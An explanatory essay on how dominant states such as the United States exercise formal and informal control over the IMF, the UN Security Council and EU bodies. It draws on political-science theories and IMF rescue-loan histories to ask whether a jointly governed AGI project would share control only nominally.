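# How leading states dominate shared international institutions, and whether a joint AGI project would differ

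## What is shared control, and when is it only nominal?

States that want to do something together often set up an international organisation, a body with its own rules, budget and staff, and share control of it. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is one of the most powerful. It lends to countries in financial crisis and monitors the economic policies of its 191 members, and the more money a member commits, the more votes it has. The United States has the most, with 16.49% in December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025), a briefing for American legislators. Many observers say that the US runs the Fund, although a member with about one vote in six should lose fairly often. In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), which draws on the Fund's archives and on interviews with its staff, the political scientist Randall Stone describes a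 "back channel" through which the US controls the organisation. In October 2026 GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* said that US voting power gives the country "considerable control" over the Fund's policy and the use of its money.

Either votes are a poor measure of who controls the IMF, or observers are mistaking agreement with the United States for obedience to it. Both are probably partly true, and the same uncertainty applies to any institution in which one member is much stronger than the rest.

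Shared control could also be only nominal in a joint AGI project, meaning a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that several governments sponsor and formally oversee together. AGI has several definitions; here it means AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. The project's members would have to settle who decides what before anyone had experience of running such a project. The closest precedents are older bodies where one member brought most of the money, power or technology. If written rules failed to restrain the strongest member of those bodies, a founding treaty for AGI with similar rules would give the other governments less control than it promised.

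### How members divide control

The simplest rule gives each state one vote. The UN General Assembly works this way, but under the UN Charter its main power is to discuss matters and make recommendations. A strong state gives up little by accepting an equal vote on recommendations it can ignore.

International institutions that handle money usually give more votes to members that contribute more. Each IMF member has a quota, a financial subscription that broadly reflects its weight in the world economy. It gets one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (the Fund's own unit of account) of quota, plus the same number of "basic votes" as every other member. Under a 2008 reform, basic votes make up 5.502% of the total, according to an IMF document on quotas. Split among 191 members, that is about 0.03% each, and the United States has more than 500 times as many votes as a member would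 have from basic votes alone. The World Bank, the IMF's sister institution for development lending, also weights its votes. The American share in its main lending arm was 16.05% in April 2026, according to the World Bank's *United States* page.

A body can require a supermajority for a decision, such as 70% or 85% of the votes, instead of a simple majority. The higher the required share, the smaller the group that can block a decision. Under unanimity, any single member can block one. A charter can also give this blocking power only to named members, which is what people usually mean by a veto.

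Many bodies rarely vote. The IMF (2024) says its Executive Board, the 25 directors who conduct its daily business, normally decides by consensus. Consensus generally means that discussion continues until nobody insists on an objection, which is a weaker condition than everybody saying yes. Voting weights still matter. Under the IMF's *Qualifiers Used in Summings Up of Executive Board Meetings*, the chair must consider which majorities a formal vote would need when summing up a discussion, so an objection from a director with 16% of the votes counts for more than one from a director with 2%. Stone found something similar in the G-7, the club of large rich democracies that long guided the IMF from outside. The United States had substantial control over the G-7's agenda and the others tended to defer to its proposals, so members' right to object was weaker than a formal veto would have been.

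Finally, members can delegate decisions. The IMF's Managing Director runs the "ordinary business" of the Fund under the Board's "general control" and owes a duty to the Fund alone, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office. Other bodies delegate disputes to judges. Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, argues that whether delegation to neutral officials protects weaker members depends a lot on who receives the power. Executives with wide discretion are fairly easy to lobby in private. Judges have to justify their rulings with legal reasoning, and a government that pressures them looks illegitimate. Assemblies of states fall somewhere in between, because their debate is open but a strong state can still shape the agenda beforehand.

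### What the IMF's 85% rule does

Major IMF decisions need 85% of all votes. These include changing quotas, selling gold, creating new special drawing rights and forcing a member to withdraw (IMF 2016, appendix). Amending the Fund's founding treaty requires 85% of the votes and the support of three-fifths of the members, so a few large economies cannot rewrite it by themselves.

Any member or group with more than 15% of the votes can block a decision that requires an 85% majority. The United States has 16.49%, so it can block one alone, because the other 190 members together have only 83.51%. To pass such a decision, however, the United States needs another 68.51% from other members.

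The United States is the only member with this power, but others can get it by combining their votes. HK01's *世行行長美國定、IMF總裁歐洲定 布雷頓森林體系裡中國拿到什麼* (2026), a republished commentary, lists the shares for September 2026: the United States still at 16.49%, Japan at 6.14%, China at 6.08%, Germany at 5.31%, and France and Britain at 4.03% each. Japan, China and Germany together would have 17.53%, enough to block, but they might never act together, and the United States has no partners to persuade. Successive US governments seem to have understood that the veto matters more than the size of their vote share. The Congressional Research Service's *China’s Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) notes that the United States has let its share fall over the years, which made room for new members and reduced its financial commitment, but has taken care to keep the veto.

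The 85% rule does not cover loans, which need only half the votes. The United States cannot block a loan alone, and it would need another 33.5% of the votes to approve one. Even the six largest members together have only about 42%. The United States also cannot, on its own, block decisions that require 70%, such as setting the interest that borrowers pay. So its veto protects it against changes to the institution but gives it no direct control over who gets a rescue loan or on what terms. If Washington does steer the loans, it must be doing so by some other means.

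### What the Security Council's rule does

The UN Security Council has fifteen members, ten elected and five permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Article 27 of the Charter, reproduced in the United Nations' *Voting System*, requires nine votes for any decision. Those nine must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members" unless the matter is procedural.

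A permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution, although that phrase, taken literally, would make an abstention a veto. *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) recounts how this practice developed. In April 1946 the Soviet delegate abstained on a draft about Spain, saying that his negative vote would have blocked it, and the Council treated the draft as adopted. Dozens of similar cases followed, and in 1971 the International Court of Justice endorsed the practice. In December 1973 a resolution on a Middle East conference passed with the votes of the ten non-permanent members alone, as four permanent members abstained and China did not take part.

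The working rule is therefore nine votes in favour and no permanent member against. Here too, a privileged member can block a decision but cannot pass one alone. Even all five permanent members together need four elected members, and any seven members can defeat a draft without a veto by withholding their votes. *The Procedure of the UN Security Council* describes a draft that got only eight votes because the United States and Australia opposed it and five others abstained. It was already one vote short, so the American vote did not count as a veto. On procedural questions, as Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* explains, a permanent member's "no" has no special force, although in the early years members disputed which questions were procedural.

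### Formal power, informal power and the outside option

Neither rule gives the strongest member command of the body. To explain how that member can still get its way, Stone distinguishes between kinds of power.

Formal power is the control that the written rules give a member through votes, vetoes and committee seats. Informal power is the ability to get results within the body by bypassing its normal procedures, for example by lobbying management before the board has seen a proposal. Powerful states are better at this because they have more information and quicker access to the people who matter. Other governments also tend to give way when their own central interests are not involved. An outside option is what a state can get by acting alone or elsewhere. Stone calls it structural power and stresses that it works best when nobody has to use it, because other members will give way to avoid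 being left behind. Countries other than the United States can have outside options too. China has long been unhappy with its small voting share at the IMF and the World Bank, and the Congressional Research Service reports a common view that this helped motivate China to found the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4% of the votes.

A veto that the founders wrote into a charter is formal power. The other members may resent it, but they agreed to it and can work out in advance how it will affect them. When the United States uses its 16.49% of the votes to block an IMF quota change, shared control is operating as written. Informal dominance should refer only to what a state obtains beyond its written rights. Critics often conflate the two, which makes every use of a veto look like evidence that the rules are a sham.

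Informality does not prove dominance either. Practically every organisation has informal governance, meaning unwritten rules and expectations that modify or replace the formal ones. Abbott and Biersteker, in *Informality in Global Governance*, observe that weak states, like strong ones, use informal arrangements to get around formal structures that disadvantage them. The Security Council's unwritten rule on abstentions made the veto narrower than the Charter's text suggests. Scholars also disagree about how much of informal governance is due to power. Stone thinks most of it serves strong states. In a collection he edited, Mareike Kleine disputes this for the European Union, arguing that informal lawmaking grew there so that member governments could accommodate each other's domestic political difficulties.

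### Three questions to ask of any body

Shared control is nominal when it exists on paper but does not change what the leading state gets. (A leading state is the most powerful member of a body, or one of its few most powerful members.) To help judge whether control is nominal, we can ask whether the other members can block what the leading state wants, whether they can get something it opposes, and whether it complies when it loses.

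The power to block decisions is fairly common. The written rules of both the IMF and the Security Council give the other members ample power to do so. It is less clear whether they use it, and if they are afraid to vote against a decision, their votes do not restrain anyone.

Getting something against the leading state's wishes is harder, and impossible on matters where that state has a veto. The leading state can block a measure just by failing to act, as the IMF's latest quota increase shows. Members approved a 50% rise in 2023, but the Congressional Research Service states that the package cannot take effect without the United States. American participation requires a law, which Congress had not passed by December 2025, although both the Biden and Trump administrations had asked for it.

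A state's outside option matters most when the state decides whether to comply. It can lose inside a body and then act elsewhere, as the United States did, in Stone's account, when the Security Council failed to support its policies in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq. The other members gain much less from defeating a state that can ignore the decision than from defeating one that accepts it. They still gain something if ignoring the decision would have serious consequences for the state, so any assessment of whether control is shared should take those consequences into account.

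The answers can differ by subject within the same body. Under the IMF's rules, changing quotas requires US support but approving a loan does not, so no single answer covers the IMF as a whole.

### Why agreement does not prove control

In April 2025 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, accused the IMF of spending too much effort on climate, gender and social issues. A year later he said, "I think we are very aligned now." GZERO Media reports that in between, the Fund had scaled back some of that work under pressure from the administration. In October 2026 the Treasury welcomed the Fund's decision to fold its climate and gender units into a larger department. This is decent evidence of influence, because the changes followed a public demand and went in the direction demanded.

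The alignment alone would have been much weaker evidence. A body and its leading state may agree because they want the same thing, because the body's experts persuaded the state, or because the state asked only for what it knew it could get. In spring 2025, for example, Argentina's central bank was running out of dollars, and the IMF agreed, at American urging, to lend the country $20 billion. The loan could have been a favour, since Argentina's president is a close ally of Donald Trump, but lending to countries short of dollars is also the IMF's job. To show control, we would need to know whether the IMF would have lent less, later or on harsher terms to a country in similar trouble without close ties to the American government.

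The absence of open conflict does not show that control is shared, either, because members may never propose what they expect the leading state to reject. GZERO Media mentions reports that member countries felt pressure to censor themselves and avoid climate issues at the IMF. In a case like that, the minutes would show agreement even though the prospect of a veto had kept proposals off the agenda. Counting vetoes or lost votes therefore cannot establish whether control is shared any better than counting agreements can. The most informative cases are those in which the leading state and most other members are known to have wanted different things before the decision.

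## Why do weaker states accept bodies that the strongest can override?

Governments join international bodies voluntarily, even those in which everyone expects the strongest member to bypass the rules when it badly wants to. Stone argues that weaker members accept this because the leading state would otherwise stay out, and because in return they get more formal power, most of the time, than their own strength would give them.

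If he is right, informal dominance is part of what the members agreed to, even though no treaty mentions it. One state could then control a body during a crisis, while the members actually share control the rest of the time.

### The bargain, step by step

Stone's theory starts with a state's outside option, meaning its alternative to working through the organisation. This gives the state leverage only if using it would hurt the other members. The United States has good outside options in several fields because it can bargain over trade with one country at a time, has a global military, and issues the world's main reserve currency. But it also gains from working through international bodies. Stone notes that force costs less and works better with an organisation's backing, and that constitutional barriers generally stop the US government from responding to a financial crisis abroad as quickly,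 or with as much money, as the IMF can.

Good outside options make a state's promises less believable. A weak state can credibly promise to obey a body's rules, because breaking them and losing the benefits of membership would hurt it. A strong state can make the same promise, but other states know it would break the rules or leave if they threatened something it cared about intensely. They may therefore refuse a deal that the strong state wants, because they don't trust it to comply.

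Stone explains this as an exchange over time. In ordinary periods the members follow the formal rules, and the weaker ones have a larger say than their resources would justify. When a decision strongly affects the leading state's interests, that state takes temporary control. Members rarely agree to this explicitly, and Stone thinks they don't need to, because powerful countries will always find ways to manipulate the process to their advantage unless something stops them. The founders can decide how difficult to make this. In Stone's view, the IMF's weak Executive Board and secretive decision-making make it fairly easy.

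A leading state that overrides the rules through informal power must still face some penalty, usually bad publicity. If the penalty were too small, the state would override the rules routinely, but if it were too large, the state might lose interest in the body, which would make cooperation less valuable for everyone else. This may help explain why members leave the override informal, since a state that exercised a written right to take over would have less to be embarrassed about.

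The other limit is legitimacy. In his chapter *A theory of international organization* (2011), Stone defines it by voluntary participation, rather than by the usual test of whether members regard a body's authority as rightful. Weaker members compare everything membership involves, formal and informal, with leaving. If the leading state overrides the rules too often, leaving becomes the better choice.

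### An illustration with numbers

The numbers below are invented to show how the bargain works, and the example is much simpler than Stone's mathematical model. Each number is the value of one period, such as a year, to one side.

| | Leading state | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary period inside the body | 4 | 4 |
| Crisis, leading state obeys the rules | −20 | not needed here |
| Crisis, leading state overrides the rules | 7 | −6 |
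| Any period if the leading state stays outside | 3 | 1 |

Suppose that crises occur in 10% of periods and that something, perhaps a powerful court, could force the leading state to obey. Membership would then give the leading state an average of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−20) = 1.6 per period. It can get 3 outside, so it does not join, and the others are left with 1.

Now suppose that the leading state can override the rules in a crisis. Membership gives it 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 7 = 4.3, so it joins. The others get 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−6) = 3.0. They lose badly in every crisis but are still much better off than without the leading state, so they accept. They might well prefer a body in which the leading state always obeyed the rules, but at these numbers it would not join one.

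The result depends on how often crises happen. If *p* is the share of periods with a crisis, a leading state that had to obey would get 4 − 24*p*, which is more than 3 only when *p* is below 1/24, or about 4%. With an override, the others get 4 − 10*p*, which falls below 1 once *p* is above 30%. Between those two levels, both sides will join only a body that the leading state can override. If crises are rarer, the others can hold out for rules that bind the leading state, and if crises are more common, the two sides cannot agree on any body.

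The example also shows why overriding the rules needs to carry a penalty. Suppose that an override in an ordinary period also gave the leading state 7 and the others −6. The leading state would gain 3 each time, and would be tempted to keep overriding until the others left. A penalty of more than 3 per override removes that temptation, and in a crisis the leading state would still accept it to avoid losing 20. But if the penalty rises above 13, the average value of membership falls below 3 and the leading state stays out. So any penalty between 3 and 13 keeps it in the body and limits overrides to crises. In practice nobody could set the penalty that precisely, since it depends on how newspapers, voters and other governments react.

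The bargain also depends on each side's outside options. If the leading state could get only 1 outside the body, it would join even under binding rules, which are worth 1.6 to it, and the others would have no reason to concede an override. If the others could get 3.5 elsewhere, they would refuse a body worth 3.0 to them. If their alternative were worth −2, they would accept overrides in up to 60% of periods. Their acceptance is therefore weak evidence of how generous the deal is, since they may have no better alternative.

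The example treats the other members as a single group, but an override can help some of them. Stone notes that leaders of poor countries often find that their only way to influence an international organisation is to ask a leading state, usually the United States, to step in for them. The US wants political concessions in return. The organisation loses credibility, which may weaken its legitimacy with countries that had no part in the arrangement. The example also assumes that everyone can recognise a crisis, but the leading state knows its own interests best and can exaggerate them.

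### What Stone expects bodies to look like

From this argument, Stone predicts that members will design and run a body more informally where power is more lopsided and where the leading state's interests are more volatile. In the example, more lopsided power would give the leading state a better outside option, and more volatile interests would mean more frequent crises. Either would make it less willing to join under strict rules. As evidence, Stone notes that EU governments handle security policy more informally than trade.

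When several members are strong enough to manipulate a body, each has to worry about how the others might use it. Stone expects them either to keep their cooperation shallow or to accept more transparent and legalised procedures. In his reading, EU integration stayed at a low level for many years until the leading states accepted the more formal arrangements of the Single European Act of 1986 and the Maastricht Treaty of 1991. He explains the legalised dispute system of the World Trade Organization (WTO) similarly, arguing that governments would not have strengthened the trade regime if one of the disputants could have seized control of that system. Stone also says that the EU members' common interests had become overwhelming by the time they accepted the formal arrangements. This weakens the European case as evidence, because governments with strong common interests might have integrated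 further whatever the distribution of power.

Delegation should follow the same pattern. Executives are easier to lobby in private than courts or assemblies, so members are likely to tolerate a strong executive only where the leading states rarely disagree. Stone thinks they rarely disagreed about international finance, and that this explains why members tolerated the powers of the IMF's management. If the leading states' interests diverge, he expects more demands to limit those powers.

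He also expects influence to vary over time. At the IMF, he predicts the United States will push for exceptions only for countries it considers important, and only when they urgently need money. Its influence should therefore be easier to see in rescue loans during major crises than in routine lending. A researcher who averaged over all of a body's decisions could find that it mostly followed its rules and miss the few occasions when the leading state took over.

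Stone expects that as the United States' outside options get worse, it will show more restraint and formal rules will matter more. He saw a sign of American decline when the G-20, a wider group that includes large developing countries, took over much of the G-7's role. But he also notes that Washington managed the change with little effort. Bessent's public demands on the IMF in 2025 are hard to reconcile with growing restraint, though Stone's prediction could still hold if US outside options in finance had not become much worse.

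The least testable part of the theory is the claim that members leave when the leading state goes too far. In 2011 Stone wrote that the IMF had tilted so far towards American preferences that it had lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world, but developing countries did not leave in large numbers. If legitimacy means voluntary participation, they must have been withdrawing in smaller ways, for example by avoiding IMF loans where they could or putting effort into alternatives such as the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. That is plausible, but unless researchers measure this kind of withdrawal, any body that still has members would count as confirming the theory.

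### Do members simply want cheaper cooperation?

An older explanation puts less weight on the leading state. Robert Keohane argued in 1984 that states create institutions to cut transaction costs, the effort and expense of finding partners, bargaining with them and enforcing the result. Weaker states would then accept an international body because it saves them trouble. Stone illustrates this reasoning with traffic lights, which exist because they reduce accidents, but adds that somebody still has to decide which traffic gets priority.

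According to Stone, Keohane held that the most powerful states create institutions for their own purposes and generally tilt them in their own favour. Keohane also thought it naïve to expect institutions to be efficient. His favourite counterexample was OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, which may serve its members well while harming everyone else. Stone mainly disagrees with later scholars who kept the part of the explanation about transaction costs but dropped most of the part about power. They argue that a body's design depends on the problem it has to solve, and that informality is useful to everyone when governments need speed or secrecy.

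To distinguish this view from Stone's, we would have to check whether power explains anything about a body's design that the nature of the problem does not. In the collection Stone edited, Barbara Koremenos tried something close to this with a random sample of international treaties. She first used the type of cooperation problem to predict which treaties would contain formal enforcement provisions. She then found that the distribution of power helped to explain why some treaties lacked the provisions she had predicted. Several of these treaties were enforced informally, sometimes by great powers acting alone. So transaction costs seem to explain much of a treaty's content, though power seems to explain some of what governments leave out.

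### Does the leading state bind itself?

In *After Victory* (2001), a study of the settlements that followed major wars, G. John Ikenberry agrees with Stone that a leading state has to offer weaker states something. He thinks it offers restraint. A state that has just won a war could dominate the others or abandon them, and they fear both. By accepting institutions that limit how it can use its power, it gains their consent to an order that suits it. It also protects itself against its own decline, because the institutions may outlast its superiority.

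Both theories predict that the leading state will give the others more formal power than it has to, so a generous founding treaty doesn't favor either theory. They differ on whether the rules still restrain the leading state when it wants to escape them. Stone expects them to give way at exactly that point. Ikenberry's argument requires them to hold at least fairly often, since other states would concede little in return for a promise that lapsed in every crisis.

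Ikenberry and Stone also differ on timing. Ikenberry argues that a state has most reason to limit its own power just after a victory, when others fear it most and it has the most advantages to preserve. Stone expects strong formal rules mainly where power has already spread among several members. If a leading state accepted a court with real authority over it while still far stronger than everyone else, and obeyed the court's rulings, that would support Ikenberry's view.

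### Do members bend the rules for weak governments too?

Kleine (2013), in *Informal Governance in the European Union*, describes informal governance that does not depend on the need to please a powerful state. She compared the procedures in the EU's treaties with how governments actually made EU laws, using more than fifty small case studies going back to 1958. On many subjects the Council of Ministers, where national governments vote on laws, can outvote any one government, but in practice the ministers avoid doing so when that government faces very strong opposition at home.

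Kleine attributes this to the unpredictable effects of new laws. A law that benefits Europe as a whole can unexpectedly do serious harm to one small group, which then organises and presses its government to obstruct or defy the law. Open defiance would make every member state less confident that the others will keep their commitments. All of them therefore gain by bending the rules a little for the government under pressure, even if it governs a small state.

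Her opening example is a 2007 dispute over cider. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, put forward a definition of wine that covered only products made from grapes. Producers in the German state of Hesse would have had to rename their traditional "apple wine". Parties campaigning in a state election competed to denounce Brussels, and there were half-serious calls for Hesse to leave the EU. The Council could have outvoted Germany, but it referred the proposal to an informal committee of government representatives, which gave way to Germany and demanded nothing in return.

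We cannot tell from this case alone whether Kleine or Stone is right, because the government that got its way was Germany's. Kleine's broader results matter more. She found that informal practices largely varied with how unpredictable the domestic costs were in each policy area, and Stone acknowledges that she found no evidence of deference depending on a state's material resources.

An arrangement like this gives governments a reason to exaggerate their difficulties. Kleine argues that the EU's members deal with the problem by relying on the Council presidency, which rotates among governments every six months. The others can trust the government in office to judge whether another member is really in trouble, provided it has nothing to gain from a concession. According to Stone's summary of her work, a government that does have something to gain leaves the matter to the next presidency. Any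 member can have this influence when its turn comes.

Kleine and Stone disagree less than one might expect. She accepts that Germany could use informal governance to take control of monetary policy, because most other euro countries depend on Germany far more than it depends on them. She thinks the single market is different, since no member, not even Germany, could viably stay outside it. (Britain has since left, so leaving is possible, but she may still be right that members have little to gain from it.) Stone suggests that she studied routine laws with fairly low stakes, and that she might have found more evidence of power in the bailouts of the euro crisis. Perhaps each theory is right under different conditions. But if scholars decide which conditions applied only after seeing who won, neither theory can be proved wrong. They would need to judge the stakes, and how much the members depend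 on each other, before looking at the outcome.

Kleine and Schramm (2025), in *Taming of the shrews*, studied what happens when a government abuses this goodwill. They examined two disputes in the European Council, where the heads of the EU's governments decide by consensus. Other leaders believed that David Cameron of Britain was exploiting their willingness to help and that Viktor Orbán of Hungary was refusing to reciprocate. Kleine and Schramm found that these leaders united against the offender only when the dispute became prominent in their own countries and threatened to hurt them politically. They included Britain partly to see whether a large country is harder to discipline, but two cases cannot settle that. They call their study a "plausibility probe" because leaders' motives in closed negotiations are difficult to document.

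Many real cases fit several of these theories at once. When a powerful government with angry voters gets an exception, either Stone's focus on power or Kleine's focus on domestic pressure could explain it. Other cases would be more informative. If a small state with no powerful ally regularly won exceptions because of trouble at home, that would support Kleine. If a leading state got its way on a foreign-policy matter that few of its voters had noticed, that would support Stone. Ikenberry's argument requires cases in which a leading state lost on something it cared about intensely, could have ignored the result, and complied anyway. A few such cases would be compatible with Stone's theory, since a leading state may accept a painful defeat to preserve the institution, but a regular pattern would be a serious problem for it.

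## How did the US Treasury steer IMF rescue loans?

The United States lacks the votes to decide IMF loans by itself, so it has to shape them before the Executive Board meets, or by offering or withholding its own money. The US Treasury handles the country's dealings with the Fund. Its role in the rescues of Mexico, several Asian countries and Argentina is a good test of Stone's prediction that American influence will be clearest in major crises.

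### From request to approval

When a country asks for a loan, the IMF sends a team of staff economists, called a mission, to negotiate the policy changes the borrower must make, known as conditionality. If the two sides agree, the country's finance minister and central bank governor normally sign a letter of intent listing the promised policies. The staff write a report, the Managing Director recommends the loan, and the Board approves it, usually by consensus. The Fund then pays in instalments and checks the borrower's progress between them.

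By the time directors receive the report, the staff and the borrower have settled the sum and the conditions. A director who wants changes has to reopen a deal that a government has signed, possibly in the middle of a panic. A finance ministry can therefore influence the terms more easily by phoning the Fund's management while the mission is still negotiating. In the 1990s, Lawrence Summers, who ran international policy at the Treasury, often did this by calling his friend Stanley Fischer, the Fund's second-in-command.

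A member's quota limits how much it can normally borrow. In the mid-1990s the limits were 100% of quota in one year and 300% in total. They were 145% and 435% in 2018, and 200% and 600% in 2025. The Board can make exceptions, and it made one for every loan in this table.

| Loan | Amount | Share of quota | Normal limit on total borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, February 1995 | $17.8 billion | 688% | 300% |
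| Thailand, August 1997 | about $4 billion | about 500% | 300% |
| Indonesia, November 1997 | $10 billion | 490% | 300% |
| South Korea, December 1997 | $21 billion | 1,939% | 300% |
| Argentina, 2018 | $57 billion, after an increase | 1,227% | 435% |
| Argentina, April 2025 | $20 billion | 479%, on top of older debts | 600% |

When investors flee, a country can need much more than its quota would suggest, so a loan above the limit isn't necessarily a favour. But once the limit no longer applies, somebody has to choose the amount, and pressure can influence that choice.

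### Mexico and the missing $20 billion

In December 1994 Mexico devalued the peso, and investors withdrew their money so quickly that the government nearly defaulted. It had told the Treasury, but not the IMF, about its plans, and Fischer learned of the devaluation when a Treasury official mentioned it during a late-night call about the Middle East.

In early January the Fund's managers thought they could lend Mexico about $2.5 billion, or 100% of its quota. Michel Camdessus, the Managing Director, then flew secretly to Mexico City and promised an "extraordinary effort". By 26 January the proposed loan had grown to $7.8 billion, or 300% of quota. The United States was to provide most of the rescue by guaranteeing $40 billion of private loans to Mexico, if Congress agreed.

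*Tequila Hangover*, a chapter of the IMF's official history, gives an almost hourly account of how that plan collapsed. On the evening of 30 January, the Speaker of the House of Representatives told the White House that the guarantees would be defeated. Around midnight, President Clinton decided to lend Mexico $20 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund, a pool of Treasury money he could use without congressional approval. Summers phoned Fischer with the news at one in the morning. Fischer asked him to delay the announcement until they could enlarge the package, but Summers thought that was impossible.

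Fischer woke Camdessus shortly before six, and by seven Camdessus had decided to ask the Board for $17.8 billion instead of $7.8 billion. When Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin asked whether he could deliver that much, Camdessus replied that the Board would have to approve it if it wanted him to stay.

The directors heard about the increase at nine on the morning of 31 January. Some reacted bitterly, because it looked as if Camdessus had committed the Fund after talking only to the Americans. Clinton and the IMF announced the new package about two hours later. Directors normally have three weeks to study a loan proposal, but they received the revised report at midday on 1 February and met that evening.

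When the meeting ended at 11:30 p.m., seven European directors with about 32% of the votes appeared to oppose the loan. The directors in the seats held by Germany, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Norway formally abstained. Belgium's representative also asked to abstain but withdrew the request on his finance minister's orders. The loan needed only a majority of the votes cast, so the abstentions had no effect. The Independent quoted a British official as saying, "It has been difficult for us to keep up."

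According to the IMF history, Camdessus thought of the increase himself and consulted nobody in the US administration beforehand. Summers had not expected any increase when he phoned Fischer, and Rubin was astonished when Camdessus proposed one. An official historian might want to protect the Fund's reputation for independence, but these details support his account. Many Europeans nonetheless believed that Washington had ordered the increase. Clinton's announcement gave that impression, and Rubin publicly credited Summers with the increase. The GAO, the US government's audit office, later wrote that the United States had "organized" the whole package.

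Washington may not have needed to ask the IMF to lend more. Investors already expected a package of about $50 billion, so when the US halved its own share, the IMF had to fill much of the gap or risk a Mexican default. Camdessus asked the directors whether anyone thought he had a real choice, and nobody objected further to his announcing the increase.

Rubin applied more direct pressure three weeks later. Camdessus had planned to seek the additional $10 billion from other central banks first and use the Fund's money only to cover any shortfall. On 21 February, hours before the US and Mexico were due to sign their own loan agreement, Rubin threatened to cancel it unless the IMF promised the full $17.8 billion. He then said publicly that he expected the Fund to pay. The Board discussed withdrawing the extra money, which would have tested his threat, but left its decision in place. In June,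 Summers and Camdessus agreed over lunch how much each side would pay out that summer. European directors asked the staff to leave the later instalments unspecified. Other directors refused, though they encouraged Mexico to borrow no more than it needed.

The Treasury depended on the Fund too. No government would lend to Mexico unless the IMF assured it in writing that Mexican policies were sound. Camdessus said in a 1995 speech that the American money was conditional on Mexico's agreement with the Fund.

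The IMF might have lent this much anyway, to stop the crisis from spreading. Fischer had feared contagion from the first days, when share prices in Buenos Aires and São Paulo fell by about 6%, and Argentina soon needed more IMF money. But European directors were sceptical, and the Fund's researchers expected only modest effects on growth in most of Latin America. The German director argued that if Argentina was in danger, the Fund should lend to Argentina.

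Fear of contagion can explain why management wanted to lend 300% of quota, since management had reached that figure before the guarantees collapsed. It does not explain the overnight increase to 688% well, because the American contribution had changed but nobody had made a new estimate of the danger to other countries. The IMF would almost certainly have lent to Mexico without prompting from Washington, but probably much less.

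The European protest was mostly about procedure. On 4 February the G-7 finance ministers, including those of Germany and Britain, unanimously endorsed the loan. The abstentions were a warning to Camdessus to follow proper procedures in future, and in September 1995 the Fund adopted a formal process for emergency loans. Mexico borrowed $12.9 billion from the Fund that year and had repaid it all by August 2000, well ahead of schedule.

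### Thailand: influence without a contribution

In July 1997 Thailand ran short of foreign currency and had to let its own currency, the baht, fall. The United States lent it nothing, because Congress had restricted the use of the Exchange Stabilization Fund after the Mexican rescue and Clinton was unwilling to risk political support to get around the limits. The Treasury still changed the terms of the IMF's loan to Thailand.

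Thailand's central bank had secretly promised to deliver $23.4 billion of foreign currency at later dates, which effectively wiped out its net reserves. The IMF history of the Asian crisis reports that almost all the Fund's staff and managers thought it dangerous to publish this. The Thai government also firmly opposed it. Summers argued that the markets already had a fair idea of the problem and that the true figure would calm them. He insisted on publication and implied that American support for the loan depended on it. Fischer reluctantly gave in, and the Fund made publication a condition of the loan.

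This is better evidence of control than anything in the Mexican case, since we know what the Fund's officials wanted before Summers intervened, and they then did the opposite. Fear of contagion can't explain the reversal, because both sides already agreed that Thailand needed rescuing. Summers may still have been right to oppose secrecy. According to the history, the figure probably couldn't have been hidden for long. But the announcement showed that the whole rescue package, a little over $17 billion, was smaller than the central bank's commitments, and the baht continued to fall.

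The Fund's staff disagreed over whether Thailand should guarantee bank deposits. Some thought a guarantee would prevent a run on the banks, while others saw it as a bailout for reckless investors. According to the history, the staff resolved the dispute only because the Treasury strongly favoured a guarantee. Here the US got its way by supporting one side of a divided staff, which is easier than changing nearly everyone's mind.

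### How the US stopped a rival fund

Asian governments noticed that the United States had not contributed. Japan lent Thailand $4 billion, as much as the IMF, and six central banks in the region promised another $5 billion. The following month, around the time of the IMF's annual meetings in Hong Kong, Japan proposed an Asian Monetary Fund of about $100 billion that would not have included the United States.

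An Asian fund would have given countries in crisis another source of loans, so the IMF, and the Treasury behind it, would have had less say over their policies. The journalist Paul Blustein, who interviewed many of the officials involved for *The Chastening* (2001), describes the American response. Summers phoned Eisuke Sakakibara, the Japanese official behind the plan, late at night to complain. Rubin and Alan Greenspan, the head of the US central bank, wrote to other finance ministers in the region to argue against it. China didn't support the proposal, and Japan dropped it. In November Asian and American officials meeting in Manila agreed on a looser arrangement that kept the IMF at the centre.

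No rule gave Washington a veto over a fund it wasn't joining. Japan could have gone ahead with any willing neighbours, but that meant defying its main ally without China's support. The American objections had some merit, because a second lender with softer conditions might have let governments put off painful reforms. The IMF's management opposed the plan for similar reasons. But contagion was a reason to create the Asian fund, since the region was about to need much more money. Washington wanted to stop the crisis from spreading, but it also wanted the rescue to go through an institution where it had a large say.

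### Indonesia: pressure that the borrower ignored

By October 1997 the crisis had reached Indonesia, where the IMF seems to have been ready to lend without American encouragement. Fischer had offered President Suharto a precautionary credit line at the start of the month, before the currency's sharpest falls. The US influenced the negotiations and the loan conditions more than the decision to lend.

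When the talks stalled, Summers phoned Indonesia's finance minister and seemed to promise substantial American money as a backup, which helped revive the talks. After the Board approved the loan, the staff disagreed about whether Indonesia should keep interest rates high. The mission's leader consistently told the Indonesians to raise them, but the IMF history says he did so only because the Fund's management and the US authorities were pressing him.

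By January 1998 the first agreement had failed. Clinton, the German chancellor and the Japanese prime minister phoned Suharto to urge him to accept a new one, and Summers flew in with a personal message from Clinton. Suharto signed a long list of reforms on 15 January, while photographers captured Camdessus standing over him with folded arms. The list was so detailed that it required Indonesia to dismantle its clove and vanilla marketing boards by 1 February.

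The programme was only partly Washington's work. Many of the reforms came from Indonesian officials who wanted to break the monopolies of Suharto's family and friends, and World Bank staff in Jakarta drafted much of the detail. Japan also pressed Suharto, although it disagreed with parts of the programme.

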